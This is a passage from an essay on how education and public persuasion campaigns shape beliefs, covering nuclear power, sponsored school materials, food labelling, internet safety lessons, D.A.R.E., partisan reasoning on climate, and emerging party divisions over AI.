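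The campaign may have worked, at least for a while. The historian Peter Kuznick cites American government surveys in Japan, where an Atoms for Peace exhibition had toured the main cities. The share of Japanese people who saw atomic energy as harmful fell from 70% in 1956 to 30% in 1958. But the sponsor's own government collected these figures, the surveys had no comparison group, and Japanese newspapers and politicians were promoting nuclear power at the same time.

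Walt Disney's television film *Our Friend the Atom* came out in January 1957, and American schools showed it for years. General Dynamics, which had built the first nuclear submarine, helped produce it. The presenter, the physicist Heinz Haber, compared the atom to a genie that a fisherman lets out of a bottle and then tames. He clearly explained a chain reaction using a roomful of mousetraps and ping-pong balls, a demonstration that science teachers still use. The children who first saw the film were roughly 30 when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Nobody compared them with children who had not seen it, so there is little evidence that the film increased support for nuclear power, which 60% of Americans backed in the mid-1970s, or that it contributed to the protesters' disillusionment.

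Japan provides the clearest case of a lesson that events proved wrong. In 2010 the education ministry and the government's energy agency issued supplementary readers on nuclear power for primary and lower secondary schools. Pupils read in them that Japanese reactors could withstand large earthquakes and tsunamis. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi power station, and three reactors melted down. The ministry withdrew the readers within weeks. That autumn it issued new ones about radiation, which hardly mentioned the accident. It added a fuller account only in a later revision. Shinobu Goto and colleagues at Fukushima University found the ministry's version so one-sided that they wrote their own reader to teach pupils to question what they were told.

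The school readers may have destroyed pupils' trust in the government, but pupils had used them for a year at most. Support for nuclear power also collapsed among Japanese adults who had never opened one, and the accident alone could explain that. It is safer to conclude that a teacher has to retract a false assurance in a textbook whether or not the pupils believed it.

Fossil fuel companies have relied more on leaving out facts. In 2011 the American publisher Scholastic sent tens of thousands of teachers energy lessons for nine- and ten-year-olds that the American Coal Foundation had paid for. The lessons covered the advantages of coal but not its pollution or its effect on the climate. Scholastic stopped distributing them after campaigners and the press objected. In Oklahoma, a state board funded by oil and gas producers has given schools science kits and a picture book, *Petro Pete's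 Big Bad Dream*, in which a boy wakes up to find everything made from oil has vanished. Such material is common. The American consumer organisation Consumers Union reviewed sponsored classroom materials in 1995 and judged nearly 80% of them biased or incomplete.

That review assessed the materials and did not test any pupils. Two experiments suggest that sponsorship can have opposite effects, depending on whether the audience notices the sponsor. In 2017 John Besley and colleagues asked Americans to judge proposed research into the health risks of food, and randomly varied which organisations would take part. People thought worse of the research if a food company was involved, and adding a university or a government agency as a partner did little to restore their confidence. But Hovland and Weiss's students forgot within a month why they had doubted *Pravda*. A child who learns about coal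 from an appealing worksheet may never notice who paid for it, and may remember the advantages of coal long after forgetting the worksheet. A sponsored lesson could therefore persuade pupils for years, until someone exposes the sponsor.

### Vermont's labels

Food companies in the United States long resisted labels on genetically modified food because they expected shoppers to read them as warnings, though there were reasons to expect labels to reassure shoppers instead. Poortinga and Pidgeon's British respondents named labelling as one condition for trusting the regulation of modified crops, along with public consultation, a test to detect modified produce, and making companies liable for damage. Each of these, like Slovic's citizens' board, would let people check on the industry or give them some power over it.

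Vermont became the first state to put a labelling law into force, in July 2016. Jane Kolodinsky of the University of Vermont and Jayson Lusk of Purdue University used it as a natural experiment, which they published in 2018. They combined surveys of Vermonters with national surveys from 2014 to 2017, covering more than 7,800 people in all, and placed everyone's attitude to modified food on a five-point scale. They then compared the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere:

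effect = (Vermont after − Vermont before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

In an invented example where average opposition fell from 4.0 to 3.4 in Vermont and rose from 3.4 to 3.5 elsewhere, the effect would be −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7 points. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the influence of anything that affected the whole country, such as news about a food scare. Kolodinsky and Lusk estimated that the labels reduced opposition by 19%. They suggested that labels give shoppers a sense of control, which fits Pauer and colleagues' later finding about trust.

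The result is good evidence against the prediction that labels would frighten people, but weaker evidence that the labels calmed them. The samples were large, but only one state had the law, so anything else that happened in Vermont at the time could have caused the change. One obvious candidate is the end of the campaign for the law, because activists who had spent years telling Vermonters why they should worry about modified food had less reason to do so once they had won. The Vermont and national figures also came from separate surveys, so a difference in how researchers ran them could look like a change in opinion.

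Vermont's labelling law was in force for less than a month before Congress overrode it, but several large companies had already begun labelling their products across the country. That would tend to hide any effect, because some of the comparison group saw the labels too. Vermonters had also wanted labels, and people who had never thought about modified food might react differently to one that suddenly appeared on their cereal.

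Attitudes in a survey may also not predict what people buy. Aaron Adalja and colleagues later studied grocery sales and found no sign that the mandatory labels changed what Vermonters bought. The public debate over the law had more effect, because it drew shoppers towards products that companies advertised as free of genetically modified ingredients.

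## Internet safety: warning of the wrong danger and teaching rules without skills

The coal industry and the Japanese nuclear authorities had a stake in what pupils believed, but most of the people who taught American children about the internet in the 2000s were police officers, teachers and charity workers who only wanted to protect them. Pupils and parents had little reason to distrust them. Yet for years these adults warned children about a crime that seldom happened the way they described.

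### What the lessons taught

In 2005, 30% of young American internet users said they had received internet safety information at school, and by 2010, 45% did (Jones, Mitchell and Walsh, 2014, *A Content Analysis of Youth Internet Safety Programs*). i-SAFE, a leading programme run by a foundation with money from Congress, reached 24 states in the 2002–03 school year and all 50 a year later. Pupils aged about 10 to 14 had five lessons on subjects such as computer viruses, copyright, personal safety and how to identify a "predator".

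In the usual story, a man pretends to be a child, finds a victim through details she has posted, and tricks her into a meeting or abducts her. The rules were therefore that children should never give out their name, address or school, should never meet in person anyone they had met online, and should tell an adult if anything made them uncomfortable. Federal agents warned at a 2007 news conference that predators often used sites such as MySpace and Facebook as "victim directories".

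### What the police cases showed

In *Online “Predators” and Their Victims*, Wolak, Finkelhor and colleagues (2008) checked this story against evidence. They relied mainly on a survey of 2,576 American police agencies about arrests between July 2000 and June 2001, then interviewed investigators about 612 cases. In 129 of those cases, the offender had met the victim online.

| The usual warning | What investigators reported |
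|---|---|
| The offender pretends to be a child | 5% of offenders posed as teenagers |
| The victims are young children | 99% of victims were 13 to 17, and none was under 12 |
| He abducts the victim | No abductions, though about a quarter of cases began with a missing person report |
| He uses force | 5% of offenders used threats or violence |
| He tricks the victim into one meeting | 73% of victims who had sex with the offender did so more than once |

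In a typical case, a man talked to a teenager online, let her know he was an adult, brought up sex and arranged to meet her. She usually went expecting sex, and many victims said they loved the offender. This is a serious crime because a 14-year-old cannot legally consent, but a girl in that position would not have recognised it, because her teacher had warned her about a liar who would hurt her, and this man had admitted his age and was kind to her. Wolak and colleagues warned that the stereotype of a violent offender could discourage such victims from reporting the crime.

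The rule about personal information was also poorly targeted. In a 2005 telephone survey, more than half of internet users aged 10 to 17 had posted details such as their name, school or photograph. Posting them was not by itself associated with receiving more sexual approaches. Suppose 550 out of 1,000 pupils post such details, and 40 of the 1,000 hear from someone who tries to meet them for sex. Even if all 40 were among the 550, classmates would see that the other 510 had broken the rule without coming to harm.

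The rule was partly right, because young people who sent personal details directly to strangers, as about a quarter did, received more aggressive approaches. So did the 5% who talked to strangers about sex. Risk also rose steeply with the number of different risky things young people did online, and it was higher for those who had been abused. Teaching everyone to hide their address did little for this smaller group.

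The police data cover only offenders who were caught, and a man who hides his identity well may escape arrest. With only 129 cases, the true share who posed as teenagers could plausibly be 10%, though not a majority. The arrests also came before social networks became popular, but in 2007 the team held more than 400 new interviews with police and found no case in which an offender had used a networking profile to stalk and abduct a child.

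The danger has since changed. Criminals now often pose as teenage girls to get sexual pictures from boys, then demand money to keep them private. The FBI counted at least 12,600 victims of this kind of extortion between October 2021 and March 2023. A teacher who still relied on the 2008 findings would tell pupils too little about strangers who lie.

### How the error arose

Jones and colleagues write that the first programmes took their content from cases that made the news or came from the police. A few of these were dreadful, such as the 2002 murder of a 13-year-old girl by a man she had met online, which received national coverage. A stranger taking a child from her home has most of the features that Slovic's team grouped under "dread", so people remember such a case and overestimate how common it is. The television series *To Catch a Predator* later turned the search for such men into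 entertainment.

Police officers also did much of the teaching. The founder of i-SAFE got the idea from public chatrooms where judges, lawyers and police answered legal questions and children kept asking about their own safety. *I-SAFE Evaluation* (Chibnall, Wallace and colleagues, 2006) reports that officers often taught the programme's lesson on predators. In Britain, local police and Microsoft volunteers gave internet safety presentations in schools in late 2005 (Childnet, 2014).

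An officer knows the cases that reach the police, which are a poor guide to what usually happens to children online. In the year that Wolak and colleagues studied, for example, police arrested more men for approaching undercover officers posing as teenagers than for approaching real teenagers.

The arrest study's results only began to appear in 2003, so the earliest programmes could not have checked their story against them, but later ones could have. Jones and colleagues examined 33 lessons from i-SAFE and three other leading programmes, and found that some had improved. None of the lessons for older pupils still showed an old man preying on small children. But the lessons on predators contained, on average, only two of the seven messages the researchers considered well supported. None told pupils that these crimes were rare, or that someone they already knew was much more likely to assault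 them.

Jones and colleagues had drawn up the list of seven messages themselves. They worked at the same University of New Hampshire centre as Wolak, so their review is not an independent check on her findings.

### Pupils learned the lesson and behaved as before

Chibnall and colleagues followed more than 2,000 pupils aged about 10 to 14 through the 2004–05 school year. Twelve schools taught i-SAFE and six did not. Pupils answered the same survey six times over nine months. The researchers could not assign schools at random, so they adjusted the results for differences such as age, computer skills and parental supervision.

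Pupils who took the lessons scored higher on all seven measures of knowledge and were still ahead at the end. None of the four measures of behaviour changed significantly. These covered risky or rude conduct online, readiness to give details to online acquaintances, conversations about safety, and the use of personal details in email addresses and screen names.

The gains in knowledge are less impressive than they sound. On the main scale, pupils rated how much they knew about topics like cyberbullying and predators, from "nothing at all" to "a lot". A pupil who has just had a lesson on predators will choose a higher rating. On another scale, pupils estimated how likely someone they met online was to lie about their identity or try to hurt them. The evaluators scored higher estimates as better answers, without any figure for the true likelihood. The results show that pupils believed the warning,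 but a pupil who came to exaggerate the danger would also have scored as having learned something.

The behaviour result does not prove failure either. Chibnall and colleagues point out that few pupils were doing anything risky at the start, so there was little to improve. If a lesson cut the share of pupils who talk to strangers about sex from 5% to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 pupils in each group to have a good chance of detecting even this large an improvement. In practice they would need more, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other.

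Other early studies had similar results. An online safety game improved the knowledge of 338 Canadian pupils but not their behaviour. Researchers in Lancashire found that 1,369 British children aged 9 to 16 knew the safety rules but were unsure when and how to apply them in a chatroom.

Better evidence came in 2023 from a randomised trial of Google's Be Internet Awesome, a set of five lessons with online games. The programme is still current, and ISTE (2026), an international association of educators, reviewed it in June 2026. Researchers from New Hampshire paired similar American primary schools and randomly chose one school in each pair to teach the lessons. They compared 1,072 pupils from 14 schools, aged about 9 to 12, 6 to 12 weeks after the last lesson.

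The taught pupils had about twice the odds of knowing that "catfishing" meant pretending to be someone else online. If half of the untaught pupils knew this, about two-thirds of the taught ones would. The taught pupils also did better on "digital footprint" and on recognising a safe website, but no better on "hacker" or "trolling". They felt surer of what to do if someone was mean to them online or something upset them. But the trial found no significant effect on how they protected their privacy, whether they harassed others or whether they asked a parent for help.

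The lessons raised pupils' self-efficacy, which Witte's theory treats as a condition for acting on a warning, but pupils showed no sign of acting differently. The trial was small, and many pupils were too young to post much online. Four of the 18 paired schools dropped out of the comparison, and two of the untaught schools gave other internet safety lessons. The odds of harassing someone were almost twice as high among taught pupils. That difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the lessons reduced bullying.

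Population trends provide some evidence that the lessons worked. In the New Hampshire telephone surveys, the share of young internet users who had received unwanted sexual approaches online fell from 19% in 2000 to 9% in 2010, while the lessons were spreading. But during those years young people were also leaving chatrooms for social networks, where they talked mostly to people they knew. Sexual assaults reported by American teenagers began falling before most schools taught internet safety, and dropped by 52% between 1993 and 2005.

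### D.A.R.E.

American schools had already used police officers to teach drug prevention, and researchers measured the results far more thoroughly. Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., began in Los Angeles in 1983. In 17 weekly lessons, a uniformed officer taught pupils at the end of elementary school about drugs and how to refuse them. By the late 1990s, most American school districts used the program.

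In 1994 Susan Ennett and colleagues pooled eight evaluations that had comparison groups. In standard deviations, the average effects immediately after the course were:

- knowledge about drugs: 0.42
- social skills: 0.19
- attitudes towards the police: 0.13
- attitudes towards drug use: 0.11
- self-esteem: 0.06
- drug use: 0.06

D.A.R.E.'s effect on knowledge was seven times its effect on drug use. Steven West and Keri O'Neal pooled 11 studies of the program in 2004 and estimated an effect size of about 0.02 for drug use and closely related outcomes, which could easily be zero. Donald Lynam and colleagues followed about 1,000 pupils for ten years and found that at age 20, those who had taken D.A.R.E. used drugs as much as those who had not.

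The comparison schools usually taught something about drugs too, so these figures measure what D.A.R.E. added to ordinary lessons, not the value of drug education in general. But they do show that a popular programme can teach its facts successfully for years and have almost no effect on the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Internet safety educators knew D.A.R.E. well. By 2009 iKeepSafe, another of the four programmes Jones and colleagues examined, had a joint unit with it on cyberbullying.

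Some internet safety speakers also used assemblies to frighten students, an approach that Jones and colleagues say has repeatedly failed to address young people's problems. They cite a review by Anthony Petrosino and colleagues of "Scared Straight" schemes, in which prisoners tried to shock young visitors into obeying the law. In randomised trials, the visitors went on to commit more crime than young people who did not visit. Tannenbaum's team found that fear appeals usually help, but few of the messages they studied were aimed at teenagers already in trouble. The prison trials also measured later offences rather than intentions.

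### What does change behaviour

In *A Systematic Review of Effective Youth Prevention Education* (2014), Jones, Mitchell and Walsh looked for features shared by successful programmes on several youth problems. They concluded that pupils need skills practice and enough sessions, and that lessons must address a proven cause of the harm. The evidence is better for some of these conclusions than for others.

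A teacher can tell a girl not to send her boyfriend a sexual picture, or have her practise refusing by working out what to say when he keeps asking, saying it aloud to a classmate who argues back, and trying again. Nancy Tobler and colleagues compared these approaches in 2000 by pooling evaluations of 207 school drug programmes. Programmes built on lectures reduced drug use by about 0.05 standard deviations, and those in which pupils practised social skills with each other reduced it by about 0.15. The second effect is still small, and it shrank when programmes expanded to many schools. Of the 16 internet safety lessons that Jones and colleagues examined most closely, only one included role play.

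**Repeated sessions.** Chibnall and colleagues found that pupils who had more hours of i-SAFE knew more. They also cite an evaluation of programmes for high-risk young people, in which programmes offering at least 3.3 hours a week did more to change alcohol and drug use. But researchers did not assign the i-SAFE hours at random, so schools that found time for more lessons may have differed in other ways. Time alone is not enough, since D.A.R.E. had 17 sessions and still failed. Too little time can still spoil a good design, though. Many i-SAFE teachers had so little time that they dropped the activities and lectured.

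In an experiment published in 1991, William Hansen and John Graham tested competing explanations of teenage drinking and drug use in 12 Californian schools. Some pupils practised resisting pressure from friends. Others learned that fewer of their classmates drank or took drugs than they had thought. Correcting this mistake reduced drinking and drug use, while practice in refusing had no clear effect by itself. The refusal lessons taught a skill through practice, but apparently not the skill most pupils needed.

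Several common internet rules rest on untested theories. "Think before you click" makes sense if children get into trouble by acting on impulse, but Jones and colleagues found no evidence that impulse was the main cause. A boy who posts a cruel message may be angry and mean what he wrote. "Tell an adult" makes sense if children forget that they can, but most of those who keep quiet probably know they can and expect the adult to punish them or make things worse. Rehearsing the conversation might help them more, as might adults who have learned to respond calmly.

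Hansen and Graham's result also suggests that teachers should not exaggerate how common bad behaviour is. A pupil who thinks everyone behaves that way may decide it is normal. Most young people do not bully others online or send sexual pictures, but none of the lessons on these subjects that Jones and colleagues examined included this fact.

Longer programmes have had some success against cyberbullying. In 2019 Hannah Gaffney and colleagues pooled evaluations of anti-cyberbullying programmes and found that the programmes reduced cyberbullying by roughly 10% to 15%. Many of the successful ones were intensive school programmes against all kinds of bullying. *Youth Internet Safety Education*, by Finkelhor, Walsh and colleagues, compared 12 internet safety programmes with research on online harms and recommended adding online safety material to proven programmes about related offline problems.

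McGill University's *Teaching children to be better, more critical internet users* (2026) reports that a course for elementary pupils improved their ability to find and judge websites. Children can practise this at a desk, and a teacher can see whether they do it well. Turning away an adult who flatters them is harder to teach, because it is harder to rehearse and much harder to measure. AI literacy lessons cover both kinds of skill, from spotting an invented fact to resisting a chatbot's flattery.

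### From safety lessons to age limits

In July 2006 the US House of Representatives passed the Deleting Online Predators Act by 410 votes to 15, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have required schools and libraries that took federal internet subsidies to block children's access to social networks and chatrooms, with exceptions for supervised use. It treated the type of website as the source of the danger. Wolak and colleagues later cited a 2006 survey of more than 1,500 young users in which sexual approaches came more often through instant messages and chatrooms than through social networks.

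The lessons probably did not cause the bill. The children who took them could not vote, and Congress had acted on similar fears before i-SAFE reached most schools. A 1998 law made commercial websites get parents' consent before collecting children's personal details, and a 2000 law made schools and libraries with federal funding restrict what children could see online. Congress also funded i-SAFE. Politicians and teachers more likely got the same story from prosecutors, police and television.

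Better evidence did not settle the policy argument. In 2008 state attorneys general, many of whom wanted social networks to check users' ages, agreed with MySpace to set up a task force at Harvard University. Schrock and boyd (2008) reviewed the research for the task force, and Wolak and her three co-authors advised them. The task force reported that peers bullied children more often than adults approached them sexually, and that no single technology would protect children. Several attorneys general rejected the report, saying its data were out of date.

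Age limits returned in a stronger form in Australia. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents are not fined. Denmark and Malaysia had already announced plans for their own age limits, and in January 2026 the French National Assembly voted for a limit of 15.

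Like the old lessons, these laws are meant to keep children away from places online instead of teaching them to manage there. But their supporters talk less about predators than about bullying, harmful content, and apps designed to hold children's attention. The Australian law also makes companies responsible for following the rule, whereas the lessons left that to children. A legislator who knew the evaluations could reasonably prefer this, because rules for children had done so little to change their behavior.

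A pupil who took i-SAFE at age 10 in 2004 was about 31 when the Australian law took effect, old enough to vote and to have children who use the internet. It is unclear whether former pupils are more likely to support age limits, because researchers would have to compare them with people of the same age who never had the lessons.

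## When a lesson becomes a partisan question

Republicans and Democrats both voted for the Deleting Online Predators Act, and parents of either party could welcome a lesson about dangerous strangers. American schools have had more trouble teaching climate change. The greenhouse effect is no harder to understand than genetics, but many Americans know which conclusion their friends would approve of before anyone explains the science to them. Some then judge the evidence by whether it fits the views of their political or social group, which is called identity-protective reasoning.

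### Why being wrong about the climate can pay

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, illustrate the idea with a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City. Step by step, their account goes like this:

1. The subject comes to mean something to his group. If climate change is dangerous, governments will restrict industry, which he and his colleagues value.
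2. His opinion now affects his standing. His colleagues may shun him if he says he is worried. An English professor in Boston runs the same risk if she tells her colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax.
3. Being wrong costs him almost nothing. His vote and his car are too insignificant to change the climate, so he will have the same weather whatever he believes.
4. Without noticing, he looks for evidence that suits his group and finds fault with the rest.
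5. Scientific knowledge and skill with numbers make him better at this. He can find the weak point in a study that a less educated colleague would simply ignore.

Each person is acting sensibly, but when millions do the same, the country cannot agree on evidence it needs for its own protection.

The fifth step contradicts the deficit model. If people followed their group only because they didn't understand the science, the best-informed people would do so least, and the two sides would agree more as their knowledge increased. To test this, Kahan and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. The participants also took a science quiz and were given 14 word problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and participants had to work out the price of the ball (five cents).

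People who scored higher on science and arithmetic were very slightly less worried about the climate (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09). Values mattered far more than scores. People who favoured social hierarchy and individual self-reliance rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated it at 7.4. In the first group, worry fell as scores rose (−0.12), and in the second it rose (0.08). The two groups therefore disagreed most among the highest scorers. The same was true of their views on nuclear power.

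The team had divided people by values rather than party, and the average member of the sceptical group was only slightly conservative and leaned Republican. Within each group, scores accounted for only roughly 1% of the differences in worry, so a gap of about four points between the groups would probably remain if everyone had scored the same.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, analyzed a large national survey from 2006 and 2010. On stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution, more educated liberals and conservatives disagreed more than less educated ones. On climate change, the gap between them was wider among people who had taken more science courses or did better on a science quiz. On genetically modified food and nanotechnology, political views made little difference at any level of education.

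In simplified form, their model of concern about climate change was:

concern = baseline + a × score − b × conservatism − c × (score × conservatism)

If c is zero, the gap between a liberal and a conservative is the same whatever their quiz scores. Drummond and Fischhoff estimated c at 0.095. "Liberal" and "conservative" were four steps apart on their seven-step scale, so the gap was 0.38 points wider with each extra right answer. For comparison, people with similar politics and backgrounds typically differed by about one point. But the climate estimate comes from only 141 people, and the true increase per right answer could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 points.

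### Does knowledge cause the division?

Neither team taught its participants anything, so the pattern may have other causes. Well-read conservatives and well-read liberals have often read different things. Both will have many beliefs about the climate before a researcher shows them a new study, and it is reasonable for them to be suspicious of a study that contradicts much of what they think they know. That would make informed people disagree more even if none of them cared what their friends thought.

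In studies published in 2021, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tried to separate the influence of political identity from that of earlier beliefs. After they adjusted for what participants already believed about the facts of an issue, political identity still affected how people judged new evidence, but no more strongly among sophisticated thinkers than among others. Sophistication did strengthen the influence of earlier beliefs. This supports most of Kahan's account but casts doubt on the fifth step.

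Drummond and Fischhoff suggest overconfidence as another explanation, since education may raise people's confidence faster than their understanding. They cite surveys in which people who merely thought they knew a lot about science were also more divided. Skill at criticizing studies cannot easily explain that. Educated people may also be more likely to know what their own side thinks. That would explain why genetically modified food did not divide them, since neither party had taken a clear position on it.

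Knowledge of the climate seems to divide people less than general science knowledge does. Drummond and Fischhoff found no link between the political gap and scores on a quiz about the polar regions, although their sample of 141 people was too small to rule one out. In 2016 Jing Shi and colleagues reported that people in six countries who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it. The best evidence comes from Ranney and Clark's experiments, in which lessons on the greenhouse effect persuaded conservatives as well as liberals.

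So the surveys are good evidence that more education will not close a political gap by itself, but poor evidence that a lesson on the subject will widen it. If Kahan is right, people divide over the facts when accepting them seems to mean committing to something their group dislikes. His team recommended using speakers from different communities and presenting remedies that fit different values. Nuclear power might be one such remedy for an audience that admires industry.

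### Climate lessons and the parents at home

Teachers' own political views may also affect how they teach a partisan subject. In a national survey published in 2016, Eric Plutzer and colleagues questioned 1,500 science teachers in American middle and high schools. Of those who taught about climate change, 31% emphasised both that scientists agree humans are causing recent warming and that many scientists think the causes are natural. Only 30% of the middle school teachers and 45% of the high school teachers knew that more than four-fifths of climate scientists think humans are causing it. Teachers' political outlook predicted how they taught the subject better than their education or knowledge did. Few reported pressure from parents or officials, so the mixed messages were probably often their own choice. A ministry that sends every school the same facts about AI should expect teachers to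 alter them in similar ways.

Lawson and colleagues (2019) tested whether teaching children about climate change would make their parents more concerned about it. They randomly assigned science teachers in coastal North Carolina to teach either a climate course or their usual lessons. Pupils on the course, aged 10 to 14, studied how weather and climate affect local wildlife, did an outdoor project with a community partner and interviewed a parent about changes in the weather. The researchers surveyed 292 parents from 238 families at the beginning and end of the school year. On a scale from −8 to +8, concern rose by 4.3 points more among parents whose children took the course than among the other parents.

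Lawson's team reported that children had the most influence on conservative parents, who had started out least concerned, but the evidence for this is weaker than reported. In the main model, each one-point rise in a child's concern went with a rise of about 0.8 points in a parent's, plus 0.12 points (standard error 0.069) if the parent was conservative. If conservative parents were no different from others, chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time, not the 3% the team reported. The evidence that fathers were easier to persuade than mothers, or that daughters were more persuasive than sons, is weaker still.

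The trial had other problems. Of the 26 teachers who signed up, 11 did not stay for both years, and five of them blamed a hurricane for lost teaching time. In the second year all the remaining teachers taught the course, which weakens the comparison. Parents' concern also rose about twice as much as that of the children who took the lessons, which is hard to explain if the parents were learning only from their children. The safer conclusion is that conservative parents responded about as well as other parents.

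Even that would be unusual for a climate message, and Kahan's account suggests some reasons. When a scientist tells a conservative father that the climate is warming, he may see a political opponent who will soon want to raise his taxes. His 12-year-old daughter is on his side, and she wants help with her homework. She asks what he remembers about storms and seasons rather than what he thinks of carbon taxes. He can also change his mind at home, where his colleagues won't see it. Lawson's team emphasised parents' trust in their children and cited earlier research in which politics shaped children's views of the climate less than adults'. They also mentioned Bob Inglis, a conservative former congressman whose son helped to change his mind. They did not test any of these explanations separately.

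Some parents will resent a school that tries to persuade them through their children. American civil defence officials counted on this method in the 1950s, and thirty years later conservatives accused the teachers of nuclear war courses of using it.

### The fight over nuclear war courses

Critics could guess the politics of *Choices* from the names on its cover. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned for arms control, wrote it. Its publisher, the National Education Association, was the country's largest labour union and had endorsed Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, in the 1976 and 1980 presidential elections.

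In Commentary, a conservative American magazine, Ryerson went through the course lesson by lesson. Anyone could check some of his objections. In one exercise, pupils divided 20 tokens among the parts of the "national budget" and then compared their answers with a worksheet that gave nine tokens, or 45%, to defence. Ryerson put the true share at between 26% and 29%. The course also presented a fable as science. It taught that a new way of washing sweet potatoes had spread to almost every monkey on an island as soon as the hundredth monkey learned it, and told pupils that they might be the hundredth monkey.

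Another objection was that a fact sheet was unbalanced because it listed the Soviet Union's enormous losses in war but not the people its own rulers had killed. Ryerson was especially hostile to a question asking whether adults could learn about nuclear war from young people. He compared the course to the Salem witch trials, in which, as he told it, adults filled children with their own fears and then treated the children's words as the voice of innocence.

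Phyllis Schlafly's organisation, Eagle Forum, sent a nationwide mailing urging parents to oppose lessons on nuclear issues, values, sexuality and politics. Colvin (1986) reports in *California Backs 'Nuclear-Age' Studies* that she accused the union of imposing its political agenda on "children who are captive in the classroom". She also thought schools should not lead children to believe they could solve adult problems. A different sponsor and correct budget figures would have answered many of Ryerson's criticisms, but they would not have answered Schlafly's second objection.

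Ryerson wrote that Oregon and several cities, including New York and Los Angeles, had made teaching about nuclear issues compulsory. In March 1986, California's education department recommended that the state write a curriculum on "nuclear-age issues" and encourage but not require schools to use it. In a survey for the department, 87% of respondents supported teaching about nuclear issues, but Educators for Social Responsibility, a group that wanted these lessons, had helped shape the survey. Bill Honig, the state's superintendent of schools, supported teaching the subject but was wary of the group's materials, some of which he thought were "just pushing one point of view".

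Voluntary lessons give opponents less to object to, because the state is not forcing them on anyone's child. But they go mainly to children whose teachers and parents already approve of them, as probably happened in Burnaby. The surviving articles and official reports from the American dispute show what the critics attacked, but not how many parents agreed with the critics.

### How partisan is AI?

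Until recently, American attitudes to AI did not divide consistently by party. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI (Tech Brew, 2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2025).

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether political arguments would divide people. In October and early November 2024, they ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read a statement about AI and automation by an invented politician, who promised higher productivity and new jobs in one version, warned of job losses and worse working conditions in another, and did both in a third. The rest read no statement.

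Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements mostly affected people who had started with the opposite view, so they tended to make opinions more similar. The share of people willing to sign any petition about AI was about three points lower among readers of the optimistic and combined statements, and those still willing to sign were more likely to choose a balanced one. The researchers found no significant difference between how people on the left and right reacted. When 2,991 of the participants answered again about two months later, the effects on their policy views had disappeared.

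This is good evidence that arguments about AI and jobs did not polarise people in 2024, but much weaker evidence that AI will stay out of party politics. The researchers invented the politician so that nobody would mistake the statement for a real leader's, but if Kahan is right, people react to which side an argument is associated with. A warning from Donald Trump or a well-known Democrat might have had a very different effect. The statements were also about the economy, so the experiment does not show how people would react to warnings about loss of control or extinction.

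American opinion has since started to divide by party. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but by May 2026 Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable. Polls from the following months also show partisan differences on AI itself. They include YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey (2026) and a poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

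| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | June 2026 | 34% | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |

The questions differ, so the table does not show how quickly opinion changed. But Republicans used to be the more worried party and are now the less worried one. AI systems became far more capable over the same years, which is no obvious reason for Republicans in particular to worry less.

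The parties are not yet fully divided over AI. More than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and views on protecting workers are much the same. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In Labow's figures, 23% of adults trust the Democrats more, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a small Republican lead in another September poll. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that independents sided with the Democrats and that 71% of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI.

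Competition with China is the issue most likely to divide the parties further. Trump has declared that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and he opposes slowing down in case China gains an advantage. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether to slow down if it meant falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. People can therefore agree about the danger but disagree about the remedy. In Kahan's account, a remedy that offends one side eventually makes that side doubt the danger as well.

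Regulation could divide Democrats and Republicans too, though perhaps not permanently. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Democrats may simply distrust a government that Trump runs, in which case the parties could swap places again under another president.

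It is harder to tell whether the environmental impact of data centres is a partisan question. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that data centres became prominent in major races before the midterm elections, and that Democrats care more than Republicans about limiting AI's environmental harm. Yet PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presented a poll on the same subject as an example of the parties agreeing. People can object to a data centre near their home or farm without sharing environmentalists' politics.

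Polls cannot show whether Trump changed his supporters' minds about AI or said what they already thought. Researchers could find out by giving people the same warning about AI, attributed to a Republican, a Democrat or no one. For now, a lesson on how developers might lose control of an AI system covers something most people in both parties want to prevent. A lesson that ends by asking pupils to support a pause in AI development would put many Republican families in the refinery worker's position, because they would have to side against their own party to accept it.

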